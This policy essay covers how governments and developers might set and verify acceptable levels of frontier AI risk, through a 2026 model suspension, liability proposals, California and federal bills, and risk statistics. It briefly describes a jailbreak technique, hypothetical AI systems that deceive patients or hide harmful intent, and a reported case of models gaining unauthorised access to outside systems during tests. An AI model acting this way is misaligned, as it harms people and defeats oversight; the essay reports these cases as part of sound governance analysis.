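In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Officials had described a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic understood the technique to be asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

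The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used a power to tell an individual company, in a confidential letter, that it needs a licence to export something. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. It was also unclear whether a company exports a model when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and a user of Fable never receives the model itself. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

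The government next asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to The Next Web. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more closely with the government. Access returned the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

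The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner noted in the legal publication Lawfare that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*).

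Adam Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, explains why he calls this licensing. He argues that no single step amounted to a licensing system, but that after the action against Anthropic, every developer had reason to treat a government request as an order. He thinks the action itself may have been legitimate, but he worries about a secret power that a president could use to give one political party early access to a model before an election, or to hold back a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

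### What level of risk did the government apply?

Nobody outside the government knows what risk threshold it used when it restricted a frontier AI model under export law, and it may not have used one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight of truly dangerous models but calls this decision arbitrary, because it was based on neither formal testing nor an agreed threshold. Export law made it easy to avoid stating a level of risk, since its rules mainly depend on what a company is sending, to whom and for what use.

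The government's threshold is also hard to infer from its actions. Suppose models already on the market let attackers carry out 1,000 serious break-ins a year, and Fable would add ten. If the limit is 50 additional break-ins per model, Fable passes. If the limit is 500 for all models together, the government should have acted against Anthropic's competitors too. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, neither rule explains why only its models had to be withdrawn.

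Officials may have had a better reason, which is that Fable's underlying cybersecurity abilities were unusually strong, so even a small hole in its safeguards could have been an early sign of a much larger one. Thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities, but Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually. An official quoted by Transformer said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. By that reasoning, an unchanged model could be too dangerous in June and acceptable in July. But Anthropic also improved its safeguards before the government relented, so an outsider cannot tell whether the risk had fallen below some limit or the two sides had simply reached a deal.

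Anthropic warned that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, new releases would stop across the industry. Anthropic's own standard was that Fable's risks were comparable to those of models already in use. Standards that compare new models with existing ones can let the accepted level of risk rise over time.

The episode shows that a government with the power to stop a model won't necessarily say how much risk is too much. It doesn't refute the case for a public inspector, because supporters want a statutory agency with published rules.

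### Staff, pay and speed

Those who favour private verifiers usually reply that public agencies cannot do the testing well. The U.S. government's main team for testing models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Third Way says observers across the political spectrum agree that it is "understaffed and under-resourced". Developers pay far more than agencies for the same specialists, and they change their models faster than agencies write rules. Amodei adds an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well.

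Congress could solve much of the pay problem. For example, 200 specialists at $1 million a year each would cost an agency $200 million a year, or about $33 million from each of six frontier developers if the agency charged them fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and Congress has let several financial regulators pay more than the normal federal scale. But Congress might not do the same for AI, and if it did, a later Congress could undo it.

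The argument about speed is stronger. The Commerce Department acted within three days of Fable's launch, but it seems to have skipped slow steps such as a formal test and a public explanation. An agency that had to do both would take longer. A statute could set deadlines, but an agency that ran out of time would have to either approve a model it had not finished testing or block one that might be safe.

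Private verifiers are not ready either. No institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale, according to the proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The government would still need experts to supervise the verifiers, which is why Third Way says that both routes depend on a properly funded CAISI. Frontier AI also has too few developers to produce the large savings that Hadfield and Clark expected from supervising private regulators instead of companies. If six frontier developers used three verifiers, the government would supervise three organisations instead of six. That would save some work, but a shortage of government experts would remain a serious problem.

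### Letting developers weigh the harm

The most developed case for doing without a government threshold relies on liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

In ordinary negligence cases, courts focus on how carefully someone acted. If a driver hits someone with a large car, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil argues that a developer's decision to release a model largely escapes scrutiny in the same way. A developer that carries out all the standard tests is therefore unlikely to be liable for the model's misuse, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

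Strict liability would make developers weigh the damage a release might cause when deciding whether to go ahead. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model now instead of waiting a year for better safeguards. If an early release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected cost is $1 billion, and the developer goes ahead. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected cost is $5 billion, and it waits. The government doesn't have to choose an acceptable probability. A fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 would block both releases, including the first, whose benefits, at least as measured by profit, exceed its expected harm.

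Weil also thinks developers are in a better position than regulators to make the judgement. They know their models best, and no regulator can write rules that would guarantee safety, because AI safety is an unsolved problem. A developer that has to pay for all the damage its models cause has a reason to go beyond today's best practice, or to wait until it improves.

The calculation assumes that the developer could pay $100 billion. The usual reply is that the developer would be unable to pay the full award long before damages reached that level. Weil accepts this and adds that nobody could sue after human extinction or a disaster that stopped the courts from working.

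Weil's answer is to charge developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial deceives some of them into joining, and they suffer serious side effects. The patients can sue, and the company would normally pay for their injuries. But the system has also shown that it will deceive people to reach its goals, and a more capable one might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked.

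This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in a million chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million a year. The most a court can collect is $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the threat of damages costs the developer

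$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million per year

which matches the expected loss. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the threat costs it $100,000 a year, or 1% of the expected loss. Weil says that if warnings turn out to be rare, a backstop such as the drug-style approval that Javorsky proposed may be necessary.

An AI system that waits for an opportunity to cause harm is a serious problem for Weil's plan, because it would give few or no warnings before a catastrophe. The plan would also still require someone to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been and how large, but a judge or jury would do so for a single case, after harm had occurred.

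Another objection is that damages cannot compensate the dead, since the money goes to relatives or the estate. Damages can still deter, because a developer that expects to pay $10 million for each death has a reason to prevent deaths. But deterrence doesn't make it fair to have exposed someone to the danger without asking them.

Weil lists further gaps. Strict liability may not reach a foreign company with no assets in the country where people were hurt. And if a developer published information about its methods and this drove its competitors to rush, the developer would not be liable for what the competitors' models did.

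### Customers and investors

Markets can put pressure on developers without a lawsuit. *AI Governance through Markets*, a 2025 paper by Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin, examines how insurance, auditing, procurement and investor due diligence can apply this pressure. For example, a hospital can refuse to buy a model without an independent audit, and a bank can charge a careless developer more for a loan. Standardised risk disclosures would help all four by making developers easier to compare.

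Customers' demands can be precise and quick to change, and they require no new law. But they mostly protect the customer. A hospital has good reason to check that a model will not leak patients' records, because it would pay for the leak. It has much less reason to check whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a power grid. Large investors may care more, because a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money if the grid failed. Even the fund would count only its financial losses. The paper does not claim that market forces alone can protect society, so it makes a stronger case for adding these channels to regulation than for replacing regulation with them.

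Some libertarians go further and would leave AI to the market. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* cites Adam Thierer as a leading advocate of this view. He is known for defending "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone can show that it will do serious harm. One reason to sympathise is that experts are often bad at predicting fast-changing technologies. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. A regulator could misjudge AI just as badly. But an industry growing at 25% a year doubles in size roughly every three years, so a government that waits for clear harm may respond too slowly to keep up with the problem.

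The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes a mandatory checkpoint mainly because it fears a future administration would use it as a political weapon. It prefers the existing voluntary tests at CAISI, to which Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024. In June 2026, however, the administration improvised a checkpoint from export law, even though the tests were officially voluntary and no statute had created one. This partly supports the institute's fear, but it also counts against relying on voluntary tests. *What Should Be Done*, in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, likewise describes the voluntary order as involuntary licensing in practice. If a legislature declines to write rules for blocking models, an administration may therefore block them anyway, without such rules.

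### The argument that standards are premature

Trade associations object, more practically, that the AI auditing profession barely exists. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records their views on a bill, sponsored by Fathom, that would have a state commission write standards for AI auditors and verifiers. In a letter about a companion bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits.

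The Chamber also doubted that a seven-person commission could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts and may take years to agree. TechNet worried about conflicts between states, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own versions. A developer could face several definitions of best practice that no single model could meet at once.

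These are good reasons to be careful about what a first standard requires. A badly chosen test could become the industry's target and draw effort away from larger dangers, much as Amodei feared early legislation would. But auditors are scarce partly because few laws require anyone to hire them, so waiting for the profession to mature could mean waiting indefinitely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the groups' letter. It concluded that the main obstacle to independent audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them and by what standards, which the bill was meant to supply. Not all of the largest developers share the associations' caution either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill that requires annual audits.

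Fathom sees the same ignorance as a reason to build up verifiers now rather than wait. One of its members wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the science needed for serious oversight does not yet exist and that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Whether this better justifies acting or waiting depends on which mistake would be harder to undo; a poor auditing standard is expensive, but a legislature can repeal it.

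### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about values. Someone who thinks only a public body may take a product off the market will not change their mind just because private verifiers find more flaws. Nor can any measurement show whether paying a victim's family makes up for a danger the victim never accepted, or how many useful models a society should give up to keep one dangerous model off the market. People who agreed on how often presidents would abuse a power to block models, which is a difficult factual question, could still disagree about how much abuse to tolerate in return for protection.

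A trusted third party could test the claim that private verifiers are more capable than public inspectors by planting flaws in a model's safeguards and asking both kinds of team to look for them. If the inspectors found 9 of 20 flaws and the verifiers found 14, the difference could easily be luck, but if they found 45 and 70 of 100, it almost certainly would not be. A similar test could give several auditors the same model and check whether they reach the same conclusion, which would bear on the argument that standards are premature.

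Weil's approach depends on the number of near misses per catastrophe, which is much harder to learn. AI systems have hacked real targets, so warnings do occur. But nobody can calculate the ratio from experience until catastrophes have happened, so a government that must choose between liability and prior approval will have to do so without knowing it.

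## Whether lawmakers have set a level of risk for AI

A verifier can check a developer against a level of risk only if somebody has set that level. As of December 2026, the main AI safety laws of California, Illinois and the European Union do not state how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes closer because it would weigh benefits against risks. In 2026, California nearly gave a public commission the job of setting the level, but legislators removed the commission about two weeks before the governor signed the bill.

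### How California's bill lost its standard

Fathom sponsored SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would submit a plan, and the attorney general would decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) lists what the attorney general would have to consider, such as the applicant's staff, the rigour of its tests and its independence from the AI industry, but the list does not specify a level of risk.

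The bill would have given the final decision to California's attorney general, an elected official, but allowed little discretion. The attorney general could have rejected a plan but not changed it, and would have had to designate at least one organisation.

Certification would have protected companies from claims for injury or property damage unless their misconduct was intentional, so the level of risk considered "acceptable" would have affected how many victims went without compensation. Suppose a certifier approved driving software that gave each car a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash per year. A fleet of 5,000 cars would have a fatal crash about every two years, and the victims' families could not recover damages for negligence. If the certifier had required a chance of 1 in 100,000, the fleet would have a fatal crash about every 20 years.

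The California Senate Judiciary Committee described Fathom, the bill's sponsor, as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the certifiers. Fathom had estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. It might therefore have ended up deciding what the bill's key phrase meant, which was a good reason for the legislature to define the phrase itself. Fathom's dual role isn't evidence of bad faith, since people who know how to test models are also likely to propose laws about testing them.

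Business and advocacy groups both objected to the undefined standard. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for objective criteria in place of "acceptable mitigation of risk". Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, wanted much clearer definitions before the legislature handed such decisions to private bodies. McNerney agreed to weaken the legal protection for certified developers. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken due care, but victims could present evidence that it had not. He also agreed to have the attorney general set baseline requirements for the plans, but none of the agreed amendments defined "acceptable".

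By June 2026 the bill gave the state a much larger role. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new seven-member commission would write two kinds of standard. Minimum standards would cover compliance with existing state law. Advanced standards would go further and include criteria for judging whether a system had reached "a level of risk that is appropriate" given its purpose, foreseeable uses and misuses, the people it affects, and the severity and likelihood of harm.

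"Appropriate" is no more precise than "acceptable", but this version named a public body that had to define the word, publish the result and review it at least once a year. The advocacy group Encode made its support conditional on the legislature appointing some of the commission's members. McNerney agreed to let the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each. The standards would still have been voluntary, so developers would not have had to stay within any level of risk the commission defined as appropriate.

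On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standard from the bill. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the change in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. One of its objections was that California had not decided which uses of AI needed independent checks or what an audit should examine. This criticism was fair, but the commission could have addressed much of it. The alliance prefers to rely on international standards, although the main one lets each company set its own objectives.

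Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the law, a state agency will designate auditors as verifiers if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI and choosing methods for doing so. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, and applicants propose their own benchmarks. The law mentions no acceptable or appropriate level of risk. A verifier can therefore measure and report a model's risk, but the state will not have defined what result counts as a pass.

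*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. A company that volunteers may pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from the company's AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

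California has left the courts to decide, case by case, how much AI risk is acceptable. If a verifier finds that a chatbot refuses 98% of dangerous requests and considers that adequate, a victim can still argue that the other 2% was too much, and a jury will decide. The Business Software Alliance says the law does not explain who identifies a standard or how, and it worries that companies will feel they must buy audits to defend themselves.

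The standard and the legal benefit of passing both became weaker. In 2025 a certificate would have defeated most lawsuits, so consumer groups had a strong reason to demand a definition of "acceptable". Under the final law an audit is only evidence, so the definition matters much less.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These rules for auditors' conduct are important, but auditors also need to know how much risk is too much.

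### What the FRONTIER Act counts as acceptable

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also write a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must retain a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies qualify.

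The FRONTIER Act does define what those verifiers must look for. Mitigation is acceptable if it is enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

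The incident must also involve a model that gives help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Deaths from separate incidents are not added together, so ten incidents that each killed 40 people would not count.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which disasters the law covers, but neither they nor the definition of acceptable mitigation sets a fixed limit on how likely a disaster may be. Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it might cause would do $100 billion in damage. If a verifier simply compares expected values, the benefits outweigh the risk at any yearly probability below 20%. If the benefits are only $1 billion, that limit drops to 1%. Safety regulators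 in other industries work with probabilities thousands of times smaller. The definition would also permit a cautious verifier to give extra weight to catastrophes.

A benefit test can also leave cheap safeguards unused. If the $20 billion model has a 1% yearly chance of causing the disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would reduce the expected loss by $500 million a year and cost only $20 million a year. The bill's definition doesn't require the safeguard because the model already passes without it, but the British duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable would.

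The definition also leaves open which benefits count. Suppose the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster is 1 in 2,000, an expected loss of $50 million. Under this definition, one verifier could pass the model by counting everything users gain from it, $5 billion a year, while another could fail it by counting only what they gain over the next-best model, $30 million. Verifiers could disagree just as widely about deaths, because the bill gives no way to compare a life with a scientific discovery or a developer's revenue.

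### Who would fill in the definition

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would get developers to correct problems. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models it covers reach acceptable levels of mitigation. Expert panels could advise on particular dangers.

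On paper, a public official approves the level of risk, but the official would do so by approving a private applicant's methods. The official could approve two plans that imply very different levels of risk, and neither plan would need to mention a probability. For example, a plan might pass a model if ten biologists without special training all fail to make a dangerous virus with its help. Even if one such biologist in 20 would succeed, the model would have about a 60% chance of passing (0.95^10). Under a plan that required 100 biologists to all fail, the same model's chance would be about 0.6%.

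The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to follow the usual federal rulemaking procedure, so the public could comment on its regulations before they took effect. The Act doesn't give the public a right to comment on a verifier's plan, or require the department to publish the plan. People could therefore openly debate a risk limit set in the regulations, but if the department only judged plans one by one, most people would never learn what level of risk it had accepted.

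Developers would also set their own capability thresholds in the safety frameworks that section 4 of the bill requires. A licensed verifier would judge whether the frameworks of the roughly five largest developers were good enough. Other developers would have a yearly audit, which would check only whether they had followed their frameworks. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for all the frameworks, which could in principle include a threshold for acceptable risk.

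### After a failing report

A verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. It would list any failures to reach the acceptable level and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the developer would send the opinion to the government. The public would see a redacted copy of the verifier's original report.

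The bill does not expressly require the developer to reach the acceptable level. Its fines for the largest developers, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or not filing reports. The bill's list of punishable violations does not include ignoring a verifier's advice. A developer could therefore receive a failing report, publish it, truthfully state that it planned no changes and perhaps not be fined. A duty might emerge later, because the Under Secretary would have to write rules about when corrective action is mandatory.

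Publicity could still hurt such a developer. Customers might leave, and after an accident a court might treat the failing report as evidence of negligence. The verifier would also have a reason to be frank, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model with an emergency order, but this requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The finding doesn't weigh risk against benefits, so a model could fail the benefit test without meeting the test for an emergency order. For example, a model might have benefits of $1 billion a year and a 3% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $3 billion a year. The verifier should fail it, but a lawyer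 for the developer could argue that a 3% chance over a whole year is not an impending catastrophe. The Secretary could argue the opposite, because "present" risk is a broad phrase.

Emergency orders would have more safeguards than the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, but the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would need a written factual basis and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. The developer could challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

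The FRONTIER Act would also make this the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law for that purpose, as they seem to have done with Anthropic's models. They would have to give reasons, but neither "imminent" nor "acceptable" would have a numerical definition.

The July version would have limited what states could do about these gaps by barring them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. A state might still have been able to pass a numerical limit on risk, but not to require the audits needed to check it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to this restriction and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

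### The bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, had pressed for the committee to amend and vote on the bill that month. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but none had reached the floor.

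By December, Lori Trahan had revised the bill she introduced with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and removed its restriction on state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version, though the two were still talking. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards and now competes with two stricter bills.

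The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, but would still rely on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet safety standards that the government sets. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the government's testing centre could limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals but warn that most of its measures would not apply for 18 months.

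The SAFE AI Act would have the government both set the standard and check whether it is met. Officials would write the standards after the law passed, so Congress would still not have chosen the level of risk itself. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by January 2027, when a new Congress sits.

Acting without Congress, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Developers can meet that deadline even if nobody has yet told the auditors how much risk to accept.

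### Limits that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it will act. An earlier version of the bill required a yearly independent audit, but the final law does not, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

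Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, largely copies the California law but restores the audit requirement. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings.

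An auditor who checks each developer against its own promises may criticise the safer company. Suppose developer A promises not to release a model that adds more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, then releases one that adds a 1 in 50,000 chance. Developer B sets its limit at 1 in 1,000 and releases a model at 1 in 2,000. The auditor must report that A broke its framework and B followed it, although B's model is 25 times as dangerous. Developers soon learn that vague or lenient promises are easier to keep. Publishing the promises helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare them and ask B to explain its higher limit.

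The European Union takes a similar approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't set an acceptable level. Developers that sign the code define their own acceptance criteria, usually as measurable tiers of risk, and explain why those criteria are appropriate. They must also leave a margin for error and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. In many cases they must bring in independent evaluators.

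The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, can question whether a developer's criteria are good enough, whereas an auditor under the Illinois law mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The Commission could use this power to gradually push developers towards a common level of acceptable risk. But it would be reacting to levels that companies had proposed, so a company that wanted a lenient level could start by proposing one.

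Two other states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut will start with its small pilot, and Virginia chose to study the idea first, with a report due on 1 November 2026. A pilot can show whether verifiers get the access they need and how much they cost, but it can show whether they use the right level of risk only if the state has said what level it wants.

| Measure | Who sets the level of risk | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | Legal effect | Status, December 2026 |
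|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Private certifiers, in plans the attorney general approves | The same certifiers | Developer | Defence in court, later only a presumption of due care | Replaced |
| SB 813, June 2026 | State commission, through voluntary standards | Designated verifiers | Any company that volunteers | Failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability | Replaced |
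| SB 813 as signed | Nobody in advance; courts after harm | Designated verifiers | Any company that volunteers | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Congress sets a benefit test; verifiers propose how to apply it and Commerce approves | Licensed verifiers | The largest developers | Fines over hiring, access and reporting; emergency orders for imminent risk | Not passed; Trahan has revised it |
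| SB 53 (California) | Developer | No compulsory outside audit | Not applicable | Developer must publish and follow its framework | Law |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer | Independent auditor, yearly | Developer | Developer must follow its framework and undergo an audit | Law |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, subject to challenge by the European Commission | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Developer | A way to show compliance with the AI Act | In use; signing is voluntary |

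### Is a vague standard useful flexibility?

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the FRONTIER Act's lack of detailed technical standards a strength. Capabilities and best practices change, so a federal law has to be able to change with them. This is a good reason for Congress to let verifiers choose the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them set the acceptable level of risk, because a limit on risk goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests.

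A better defence of leaving out the number is that an agency can set it later, as nuclear regulators did. An agency can consult experts, publish a draft and correct a mistake without waiting for a new law. A figure that Congress picked today might be badly wrong, and it would be hard to change once companies had made investments based on it. Public values can also shift, and people might tolerate more risk from a model that had begun to cure diseases.

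The nuclear example is only partly reassuring. In the decades before the nuclear regulator had a numerical level of acceptable risk, its own engineers wrote detailed rules for reactors. Under the FRONTIER Act, private applicants would write most of the equivalent rules for AI. The Commerce Department would be free to state an acceptable level of risk, but nothing would require it to, and it could meet all its deadlines without doing so.

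Responsibility for the level of risk would be hard to trace. If a disaster followed, members of Congress could say that Commerce had approved the verifier's plan. Commerce could say that the verifier had misapplied it, and the verifier could say that the developer had ignored its advice. The bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, so courts would rarely decide whether the level a verifier had accepted was reasonable.

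Congress could keep most of the flexibility and still make someone accountable for the level of risk accepted. It could require every plan to state the highest yearly probability of each kind of catastrophe that the verifier would pass, and require Commerce to publish those figures with its reasons for accepting them. If one verifier allowed 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, developers would have a harder time quietly choosing the first. The figures would be rough, and verifiers would resist giving them, but a verifier that cannot roughly state how much risk it would accept is poorly placed to certify that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

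The same amendment would accomplish less in California, because the state's agency could publish the figures, but SB 813 gives no official the job of saying whether they are too high.

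## Whether AI risk can be measured against a threshold

A risk limit binds a developer only if someone can tell whether an AI model exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues name three sources for estimating how likely a harm is: historical data, models of how the harm could occur, and expert judgement. Nuclear and aviation regulators combine all three. There is almost no historical data on AI catastrophes, so the risk models depend heavily on experts, few of whom have seen a comparable event.

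### What a clean record can prove

Suppose something has gone wrong zero times in n independent trials. If its true chance of going wrong each time is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is why the lift inspector needed about 300 clean tests to vouch for a brake that may miss 1 time in 100. For AI the rule gives little comfort. If six frontier developers had each operated for five years without a catastrophe, their 30 developer-years would show only that the yearly risk per developer was below about 10%. Showing that it was below 1.7 in 100,000, one developer's share of the national risk budget imagined earlier, would take

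3 ÷ 0.000017 ≈ 176,000 developer-years

without a failure. Six developers would need more than 29,000 years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

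Carmakers can shorten that time by adding cars, and they can learn from minor crashes, which are much more common than deaths. An AI developer has no comparable way to accumulate years of operation. Its models also change, so a clean record with last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

The record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It then searched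 about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

If a search catches only half of all failures, a clean record of n trials gives an upper bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n. The 176,000 developer-years therefore become about 353,000.

### From test scores to expected damage

Risk models divide a disaster into steps that are easier to estimate than the whole. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a method developed at the nonprofit SaferAI. An analyst chooses a scenario, such as a ransomware attack by a criminal gang, and estimates how many groups attempt it, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The analyst does this once for attackers with little or no help from AI, and again for attackers who have an AI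 model of a given ability.

Suppose 50 gangs each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 60 gangs, six attempts, 8% and $2.5 million, the expected damage is $72 million. No figure has risen by more than 60%, but the total is 3.6 times as high. A capability test that measured only one step could easily miss the size of the change.

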